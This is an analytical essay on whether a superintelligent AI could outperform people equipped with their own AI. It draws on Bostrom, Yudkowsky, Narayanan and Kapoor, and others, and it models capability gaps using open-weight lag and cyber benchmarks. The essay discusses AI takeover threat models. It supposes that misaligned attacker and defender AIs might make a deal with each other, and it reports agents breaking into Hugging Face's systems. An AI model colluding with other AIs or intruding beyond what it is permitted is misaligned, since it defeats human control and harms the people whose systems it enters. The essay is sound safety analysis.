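Barak and Edelman doubt the AI CEO mainly because the world is unpredictable. Good weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks further ahead, until even a very sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another over many years. Extra intelligence would then help most over medium time horizons, and an AI engineer would have a much bigger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI CEO would.

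They also offer evidence about people. Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations.

*Cognitive scores and earnings of Swedish men, from the figures Barak and Edelman give*

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| CEO, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEO, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
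| CEO, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

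I don't think this can bear much weight.

Boards choose leaders for several qualities at once, so the people they choose will rarely have the most of any single quality, even a very valuable one. The CEOs' scores also rise with firm size, which suggests that cognitive skill matters more in bigger jobs. The data cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would do with a company.

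Two commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so general doubts about such strategies don't rule out a takeover. The other thought the essay's split between occupations was wrong. This commenter cited Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and said that good software engineers plan far ahead, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election.

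Unpredictability also limits forecasting more than it limits the ability to adjust. A sailor can't forecast next month's weather but can still cross an ocean by responding to each day's wind. An AI CEO with no special foresight might likewise win by noticing changes sooner and deciding faster, thousands of times. Barak and Edelman could answer that short-term AI would help the human CEO react faster too, but that answer holds only if the human doesn't have to approve every adjustment.

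### Long-running agents

Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games. They gave a reason to expect long tasks to stay hard. If an agent gets its reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

With a 1% risk of failure per step, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps but only about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 steps, so the agent would almost never get a signal to learn from.

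Agents have nevertheless become much better at long tasks, and recent models can reportedly finish software work that takes a person about a week. This is compatible with the formula, because the chance of success falls to one half after about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, and halving the risk per step doubles that number. Exponential decay makes long tasks demanding, but it doesn't limit their length if agents keep getting more reliable.

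A programming agent that works for a week still has a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, because it ends with code that somebody can test. Software also lets an agent undo a mistake and try again, which Barak and Edelman list among the reasons for AlphaZero's success. A company can rarely do this with its strategy, so the progress of coding agents is little evidence of how well an AI would do as a CEO. The models METR tested also did badly when they had to design new evaluations, as one would expect if AI is weaker where success is hard to check.

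The split is less convincing for work in between. An agent that runs a six-month research project has to choose among ideas long before anyone knows which will succeed, even though the final paper can be judged on its merits. Barak and Edelman's reassurance about goals is also weaker here. They argue that a programming AI rewarded for each task separately has no reason to write a faulty test now to make later tasks easier. But if developers reward an agent for a whole project, the training encourages it to accept a loss now for a gain later.

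People may also choose to use more than short-term AI. If handing a whole project to an agent is cheaper than supervising each piece, firms will be tempted to hand it over. People with long-running agents that stay under control would then be competing against an AI that is not under control, and they would depend on the kind of agent they were supposed to be defending against.

### Institutions as part of the baseline

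Most tests of equipped people give them a chatbot and a few hours. This leaves out much of what makes people powerful under Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain what is missing. They follow Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early AI and thought people build institutions because no individual can process enough information to manage a complex world.

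Markets, bureaucracies and democracies help millions of strangers coordinate by producing summaries that leave out nearly all the detail. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. A census lets a ministry plan schools without meeting the children. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what people achieve through such summaries.

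An AI that outperforms every accountant has therefore not outperformed the system of audits, courts and markets in which accountants work. Farrell and Shalizi don't offer this as a defence of the equipped baseline, and their view complicates that defence in some ways. They regard large language models as another technology of the same kind, which may reinforce the older institutions or replace them, so we can't assume that adding AI to today's institutions makes them stronger. Institutions can also be indifferent to the people inside them, as Farrell stresses in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), so a market or a bureaucracy can beat an AI without people winning.

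### What benchmarks encourage

There is a more practical reason to test people with AI, regardless of who would win. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluations influence what developers build. Machine learning researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Developers competing on such tests have a reason to build systems that replace people, but little reason to build ones that ask good questions or help their users learn.

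One proposal is to measure how much more people can achieve with AI. The suggested first test would use real problems from open-source software projects under four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether working with it had taught them anything.

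Whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI with equipped people, Kulveit and colleagues mainly compare equipped people with the same people unaided. They don't want to abolish tests of AI working alone, which a self-driving car needs.

The proposal has drawbacks. People are slower and more expensive to test than software, and their results vary. Some are also much better than others at working with AI, so a poor team score may reflect inexperienced users rather than a poor system. Kulveit and colleagues accept these difficulties and suggest testing with simulated users in early rounds and with real people before deployment.

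It is less clear how much changing the benchmark would change what companies build, because they also pursue autonomy when customers will pay for it. Economists have good reasons to distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive, but the second kind can also reduce employment. A firm whose accountants become twice as productive with AI may lay off half of them. Even if the proposal had little effect on employment, it would still reveal useful systems that current tests miss.

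### What people use and what policy should assume

The case for the equipped baseline mixes a claim about what people do with a claim about what they should do. Narayanan and Kapoor do this openly, calling the statement that AI is normal technology a description, a prediction and a prescription, and describing AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other, so it helps to assess them separately.

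The descriptive claim, that people use AI, is plainly true. Some of the best evidence comes from AI Futures Project, which is in the other camp. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how shallow adoption was. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Kapoor emphasised in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that adoption is slow and fragmented, though AI often helps workers rather than replacing them. These figures are old, and use has surely grown.

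Each camp's forecast of how fast AI will spread is in tension with its own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would leave many of the people who face a powerful AI poorly equipped. AI Futures Project expects fast adoption, which would make the human side stronger than an unaided baseline suggests. Neither camp has to give up its conclusion, because Narayanan and Kapoor can say that slow adoption also holds back harmful uses, and AI Futures Project can say that the AI companies, governments and armed forces that adopt AI first matter most. But an average adoption figure doesn't measure how well equipped the people in a particular contest are.

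The normative claim is that policy should use people equipped with AI as its baseline. This helps with safety because a government that ignores its defenders' AI will overestimate the danger from an attacker's AI, and may restrict tools that the defenders need. Policy can also raise this baseline by training people, buying them better systems and fixing the institutions they work in. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted.

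However, people may not have good AI even if they ought to. Before allowing the release of a system that finds software flaws, a regulator needs to know which AI tools hospital security teams have now and how soon they could get better ones. A well-funded team with the newest model shows what defence could look like, but most hospitals don't have one.

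## The case that a superintelligence would exceed every human arrangement

Writers who expect superintelligence can grant that the fair comparison is with people who have all their tools and institutions, because they expect a strong enough AI to outperform those people too. They think a hospital without good AI couldn't keep up just by buying some. Their main reason is that adding people to a team greatly increases some abilities but hardly improves others.

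### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entries *Speed superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* summarise two of them. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general domains.

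People start out strongest in the collective form because they already have institutions. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence, though Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists things a group can do that no member could. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one therapist, and a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. But neither arrangement necessarily gives a patient a better idea than the best specialist would have had alone.

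*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes the collective form as strongest on tasks that split into parallel parts. A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows why this matters. If a share $s$ of a job consists of steps that have to follow one another, and the rest divides perfectly, then $N$ people can do the job faster than one person by a factor of

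$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, a thousand people are 9.9 times as fast as one, and even a billion people are less than 10 times as fast. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person's speeds up every step, including the sequential ones. It would get through a year of one person's thinking in less than nine hours.

People equipped with a fast AI can give it the sequential steps, but then they become the slow part. Suppose their AI does 99% of the work at 1,000 times human speed, while people do the remaining 1%, the checks and approvals, at the usual pace. The whole job goes about 91 times faster. An AI that did all the work at 1,000 times human speed, without waiting for human approval, would be about 11 times faster than that.

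In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that speed is an important human limitation and explains why machines win at chess. But they say it is irrelevant in most areas, because most work doesn't need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. This is a good answer when the designers know in advance which parts will be fast, but it is less reassuring when an opponent sets the pace, as a hacker can.

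Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to argue about, since nobody has met a mind far above the human level at everything. Bostrom instead compares humans with other animals. Isolated bands of hunter-gatherers take almost no part in the world's collective intelligence, yet they have skills that no other animal has, so he credits much of human achievement to the individual brain. Barak and Edelman give more of the credit to passing on knowledge. The example doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a small band also passes on what its ancestors learned.

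With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out any computation by hand, including a superintelligence's, so one might object that a difference in quality is only a difference in speed. But a large language model can use about a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, which would take a person 32,000 years at one operation a second. The person also wouldn't need to understand the word, just as an amateur who relays AlphaZero's moves doesn't need to understand chess.

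### Why a corporation isn't a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, applied this reasoning to companies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He was responding to the claim that corporations are already superintelligences, which people usually make to suggest that machines will be no more dangerous or that companies are the real threat. His reply depends on the difference between designing an aircraft and playing Go.

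Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. If a company the size of Microsoft had played Go against the world champion in 2010, it would have lost, because its other employees could have added little to the play of its best player. Something similar happened in chess when Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together.

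Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He points out in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* that a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. The mistake lasted because the traders had no way to profit from correcting it. Few companies run internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

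An AI could grow in ways a company can't. It could improve the algorithms it thinks with, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. It could become one larger mind with fast internal communication, whereas employees have to communicate in words. It could also run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Companies are restrained by other companies, governments and the public, all made up of people who think at the same speed as the company's employees, and a chief executive can go to prison.

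A reader of AISafety.info's article suggested that a group of people who interact in a clever enough way might emulate a single greater mind, and perhaps even a faster one. Nobody has shown how to do this. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that it is difficult, but they cover only ways of organising people that have already been tried.

Another weakness of the Go example is that a company that can't combine its employees into a great Go player can still divide the engineering among them and build one. In 2016, six years after Yudkowsky's hypothetical match, Google's DeepMind won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with its program AlphaGo. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as a human institution winning with a tool. Yudkowsky could answer that AlphaGo chose the moves, and that Lee Sedol wasn't designing a better program of his own in the meantime, as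 an AI opponent might.

The argument about corporations is strong against the idea that enough people amount to a superintelligence, but much weaker against people with AI, because the company in the example has no AI. To extend the argument to them, Yudkowsky also needs to claim that a superintelligence would use tools better than people do.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to tell in advance that its guess will be 10% too high. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. He considers an agent almost surely superintelligent if it is efficient in both senses, in every domain, relative to all of humanity.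 Such an agent's model of the world has to be at least as accurate as that of any human institution, presumably including institutions that use AI.

A commenter objected that this sets the bar too high to be useful. In the commenter's view, a system that is smarter than people in some ways can already be dangerous or valuable, and little changes when it becomes smarter in every way, except that people find it very hard to do anything useful. The objection seems right about danger, since an AI could win a particular contest with the best-equipped people long before it was efficient relative to all of them. But the exception is important here because the equipped baseline is meant to measure whether people can still do anything useful.

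### Supersized machines

Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking minds by intelligence. The AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, written mainly by Scott Alexander, drew on a satirical paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, each parodying an argument against superintelligence.

One of the seven arguments is that size has no single measure. Alexander adds the examples of a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, and a hot-air balloon, which seems to have negative weight. People could argue at length about whether either is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. He thinks intelligence works the same way, in that there is no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignores this will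 make bad predictions about both. Disputes about which AI beats which team would stop mattering once an AI was far enough ahead.

This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, because a vague scale can still have clear extremes. It doesn't show that AI will reach the extreme. For that, AI Futures Project relies on a separate forecast that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and that this will produce a huge jump in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecast because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside its design. The analogy with a tree shrew and Mozart also leaves out the help that people could get from AI of their own.

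Garfinkel and colleagues' parody does address that last point. Two of its other arguments are that people can enlarge themselves or join together, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. Alexander's version is a person standing on top of a train. The person and the train together are trivially larger than the train, but that does not help anyone standing on the track.

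But the comparison makes more sense for lifting than for size. A person with a crane can lift whatever the crane lifts, and nobody thinks cranes have surpassed humanity in any alarming sense. We normally count the crane's strength as the operator's because the operator decides what to lift and where to put it. The joke about the train seems silly because the passenger contributes nothing and their combined size is useless. The equipped baseline is a serious idea to the extent that people with AI resemble the crane operator.

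Whether they do depends partly on whether their crane is as strong as the other side's, and also on how well its operator can direct it. A crane operator can see when a load is hanging in the wrong place, but someone who can't follow an AI's plan may not find out that it is going wrong until it has failed. Unlike a crane, an AI may also have plans of its own. AI Futures Project argues that if the attacker's and defender's AIs are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend, there is no defence, because the two systems might make a deal with each other. It adds in a footnote that defence might be possible if only some of the AIs are misaligned.

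The parody also makes the equipped baseline look stronger than it is. A person on a train always adds to the total volume, but a person on a team can make it worse by overruling a better player. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

### The exchange over the human ceiling

The most specific disagreement is about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about trained teams with simple tools on the idea that chance limits how well anyone can forecast and that such teams are already close to the limit. Alexander agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason for it to be at the current human level.

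Alexander imagines Narayanan and Kapoor making the same claim at earlier times. In 500,000 BC, they would have said the limit of forecasting ability was an average *Homo erectus*, and in 1980, professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, so in 2010 the limit would have been a single superforecaster, and in 2020 a team of them without special tools. Alexander compares calling today's best arrangement the limit to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

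Alexander also argues that larger populations produce more extraordinary people. The best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. This is true, but the gains may shrink as the population grows. If a skill follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. The step from village to city adds 2.4 standard deviations and the step from city to world only 1.5, although both multiply the population by roughly 10,000. Alexander thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, in which case the gains would shrink less.

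One reader who agreed with the post's overall conclusion raised a similar problem. Each generation of athletes runs the mile faster, but by a smaller margin. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept endless small improvements and still deny that AI will pull far ahead, so the reader wanted evidence that AI improves differently from athletes. One plausible difference is that the number of transistors in a building can grow far beyond today's level, while muscle strength can't.

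But the running examples don't distinguish limits in people from limits in the task. The mile record levels off because of the runner's body, which doesn't limit a car. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting levels off because of the events being forecast, which would limit an AI too. Human records would flatten in either case, so we can't tell from them which kind of limit applies.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander mostly talks past them. They reject his savanna argument because it is about biology, and say that he treats rising human performance as a refutation when it is central to their thesis. They add that the limit can move. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of computation, so trained experts with fairly simple tools can achieve nearly all the accuracy that is possible.

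Alexander's critics are right that the history helps them, because every improvement on his list came from choosing, organising or equipping people better, and all of them still relied on people. But it's unfair to say that his case rests on biology, since only the savanna argument does. The move from pundits to superforecasters to teams happened within forty years, without any change in human brains. It also counts against the claim that today's teams are near the limit, because the best arrangement had already been replaced several times.

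This is harder to test if the limit can rise along with the human level, because knowing that people are near the limit is then not enough to estimate how much better next year's forecasts could be. The argument then depends on where the improvements will come from. People with simple tools can use better polls and better training. But if the improvements come from, say, weighing ten thousand weak pieces of evidence at once, a stronger AI will benefit and those people won't.

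Both sides concede quite a lot. AI Futures Project calls forecasting a well-chosen example, thinks the room for improvement may be small, and admits in a footnote that people could already be at the limit. It claims only that most cognitive skills probably have a maximum above the current human level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and that training and data could vastly improve forecasting. They also admit that their prediction is imprecise about minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poor calibration (for instance, being right only 70% of the time when they state 90% confidence) or persuaders' limited patience.

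They still disagree about how many important tasks are like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think few are. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample. People had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and the blogger argues that they weren't held back by a lack of speed. A limit on accuracy that seems to come from randomness may instead come from the abilities of the people studying the problem.

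As a fallback, AI Futures Project argues that even if nothing can be much smarter than the brightest people, AI companies could mass-produce minds as capable as Einstein or Machiavelli and run them many times faster. That would combine Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence without the quality form. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling on forecasting, they would still have to explain how people equipped with AI could compete with a million such minds.

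### A baseline that can't lose

Biologists started using AlphaFold, and a baseline of people equipped with AI counts that as biologists getting better at predicting protein structures. Some critics therefore think the baseline unfairly favors humans. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can "subsume other intelligences" into their own. To oliviahelens, this is true by construction, because once the unit is human plus AI, every improvement in AI is credited to the human. Yet an AI can absorb other intelligences too, and developers trained today's systems on human intelligence.

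The charge is correct if people may copy the answers of the AI they are compared with, because no test result could then show that the AI was ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims that could turn out false. In their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, people have only simple tools, so a clear win for AI would refute those predictions. They also infer that AI is much easier to control if it isn't meaningfully more capable than people with AI. Equal scores aren't enough to support this inference, because someone who copies an AI's answer without understanding it gets the same score but has no control over the AI. The claim that people with AI can match its scores therefore can't fail, but it is too weak to support their optimism about control. A claim strong enough to support it could be refuted, for example if well-equipped people repeatedly missed what an AI was doing.

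Narayanan and Kapoor remark that their thesis is "almost tautological" to many readers. They are referring to the long chain of causes between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Some critics might quote the remark as if it were about the choice of baseline, but that would be a misreading.

The other camp's claims are similarly hard to test. By definition, nobody can catch an efficient agent in a mistake, so if Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI seems to blunder, we should conclude that the move was better than it looked. This is harmless as a definition, but whether any real system deserves such deference is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky says that even chess programs don't yet deserve it from the strongest players. AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of self-improvement is easier to test because it gives a range of two to ten years, though its critics may have to wait until 2035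 to say that it failed.

A claim that an AI outperforms people equipped with AI also needs to specify which AI the people have, how old it may be, and what they must do besides pass on its answers. Biologists using last year's model could lose to this year's model working alone.

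## When a gap can open against a rising baseline

How far those biologists fall behind depends on how old their model is, how fast models are improving, and how much the biologists add to what their model can do. A simple formula can combine these factors into a rough estimate. People who argue about whether AI is better than humans may be asking any of three questions, and the estimate bears on only one of them, so it helps to separate the questions first.

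### Replacement, contribution and conflict

Comparing an AI with the unaided baseline addresses the question of replacement, which is whether the AI working alone can do the job as well as a firm's accountants do without AI.

A hospital that has bought a diagnostic AI wants to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than the AI does alone. This comparison measures what the doctors contribute, because they use the same system they are compared with.

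When an AI attacks a bank's network, the more urgent question is whether the bank's staff can keep it out with whatever AI they have. In such a conflict, the AI on the human side is usually a different system from the attacker, and it may be weaker.

How much people add to the AI they use doesn't by itself determine whether they can match the AI they face. An amateur who relays moves from a copy of AlphaZero adds nothing but plays about evenly against AlphaZero. Security analysts may improve enormously on the AI they have and still lose to an attacker with a much stronger one.

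Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control depends on how people with AI would fare in a conflict. Their claim about people with AI is much easier to defend when it concerns contribution, where they have the same AI by definition.

### People with perfect access

Suppose that people get the strongest AI the moment it exists, always know when to defer to it, and lose nothing by working with it. On every task they use the AI's answer unless their own is better, so

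$$\text{team} = \max(\text{people}, \text{AI}) \ge \text{AI}.$$

Say the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A person working alone answers only 40 correctly, but these include 3 that the AI got wrong, so together they score 93. A year later the AI answers 99 correctly and the person can't help with the last one, so the team also scores 99. The team never scores less than the AI, however good the AI becomes.

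This follows from the assumptions alone. It also holds for someone who knows nothing about the subject and copies every answer, so it doesn't show that people matter.

People might contribute something the score doesn't measure by deciding what the AI should work on and whether to accept the result. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that specifying tasks and overseeing AI will take up a growing share of human work. That may well be right, but a tied score doesn't support it, so it needs separate evidence.

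### A model of the gap

In practice, people wait for access, overrule correct answers and spend time checking. The following model shows how these delays and errors add up. It is only an illustration, since it is simplified and some of its numbers are made up.

Let $A$ be the score of the strongest AI today, and let $g$ be the number of points by which the best score rises each year. The human side has an AI as good as the strongest one was $L$ years ago, so its AI scores $A - gL$. $L$ is the access lag, the time between the strongest AI existing and the human side being able to use one as strong. Working together costs the team $c$ points, and the people add $h$ points. The team then scores $A - gL - c + h$, and the strongest AI working alone leads it by

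$$\text{gap} = g \times L + c - h.$$

A positive gap means the AI is ahead of the equipped people. Perfect access makes $L$ and $c$ zero, which leaves a gap of $-h$, so the AI can't be ahead. In questions of contribution, $L$ is zero because the team uses the AI it competes with, so only $c$ and $h$ matter. In questions of conflict, all the terms matter. The formula doesn't cover questions of replacement, because the people in that comparison don't have AI. They get nothing from AI progress, so the AI gains $g$ points on them every year.

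The cost $c$ includes the time people spend checking answers, the correct answers they overrule, and the false alarms they chase, and it can be large. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. They also acknowledge that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the organisation loses to a less careful rival. They prefer less burdensome methods, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong, and automatic shut-offs.

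A convenient unit for $g$ is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in February 2025, scores 142, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released fourteen months later, scores 159. The increase is about 15 points a year, or closer to 13 if measured from GPT-5 in August 2025.

*Points by which the strongest AI leads the human side's AI (g × L)*

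| Access lag | Progress of 15 points a year | Progress of 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 10 |
| 1 year | 15 | 30 |
| 2 years | 30 | 60 |

With a four-month lag, people must add 5 points more than they lose by working with the AI to match the strongest AI. With a one-year lag, they must add 15 points more. If the pace of progress doubles, both requirements double, so people with a net contribution of 5 points can be at most two months behind, instead of four.

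In the model, a lag alone also doesn't make people fall further behind. If the rate of progress, the lag, the overhead of cooperation and the human contribution all stay the same, the human baseline rises as fast as the AI and the gap stays constant. The gap widens only if progress accelerates, the lag grows, the overhead increases or people contribute less. Many critics of the equipped baseline expect progress to accelerate and people to contribute less. Experiments on human–AI teams can measure how much people contribute today.

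Index points don't measure power, however. A 5-point lead might not help an airline that has to wait for its regulator. It might decide the outcome of a break-in, because an attacker who completes only 11 of the 32 necessary steps doesn't get the data. A fixed number of points also may not be worth the same at 120 as at 160. So the formula can estimate which side has the better tools, and roughly by how much, but it can't predict which side will win.

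### How far open models are behind

The best evidence on $L$ comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They show how well equipped people could be if no AI company gave them access to its own systems. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points lower on the index.

The model predicted 5 points for a four-month lag, so the two findings may seem inconsistent, mostly because Epoch's rule for catching up is generous to open models. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months, which at 15 points a year is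 7.5 points. The stricter lag is probably better for the formula.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a typical case. It came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was then 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lead grew to almost 8 points. For users of open models, the gap thus widens whenever a closed model comes out and shrinks when the next open one does.

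In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, averaged over nearly three years. The change since then is small. The true gap may be larger than either figure, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of eight months would put open models 10 points behind. But the private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and lower their scores.

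The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

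Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has more recent figures. In October it put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, and in September it put the lag at about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The list doesn't show whether open models are catching up, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. In August 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of a year or less for models that can run on an ordinary gaming computer, which corresponds to the one-year row of the table.

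People with a weaker model can partly compensate by running it more times. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, someone could therefore make about 70 with DeepSeek. More attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if the task includes a step it can't do.

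A shortage of computing power, by contrast, can open a gap between two sides that have the same model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. One side may then be able to run far more copies than the other. An attacker with ten thousand copies has an advantage over a defender with ten, even though the formula gives them a lag of zero.

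### Who gets the strongest model first

These estimates leave out models that AI companies don't release, or release only to some customers. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol were large jumps in the ability to break into realistic systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted that ability in their general products and gave selected users fuller access through cyber programmes. When Epoch wrote, no open model had reached the same level.

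The access lag was therefore zero for the companies' own staff and short for the selected users. A hospital that wasn't a selected user and couldn't download an equally good model had to wait, and nobody could tell it how long. AISI says the lag it measured on short tasks doesn't predict whether future open models will match the recent jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

But a restriction also delays attackers. In a conflict between two groups of people, the advantage depends on the difference between their lags. If a bank gets the newest model immediately and criminals have to use open models that are six months older, the lag in the formula is minus six months, and at 15 points a year the bank's AI is 7.5 points ahead. AISI therefore treats the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

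Some people doubt that restricting models still works. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments and companies can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. However, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. These views can both be right, because an ability that only closed models had in the winter was available to everyone by summer, and by then the closed models had stronger abilities. Restricting a model seems to delay access to its abilities by months rather than years, and how useful that delay is depends on what defenders do with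 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor dislike restrictions in general. They want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does, and they worry that a few closely guarded models would create single points of failure. But they acknowledge that wide release could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever existed. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

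AI has already acted against people who have other AI. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. It is encouraging that a model several months behind was of some use, perhaps because defenders do different work from attackers. But the agents had already got in, and the article doesn't say how the defence would have gone without GLM.

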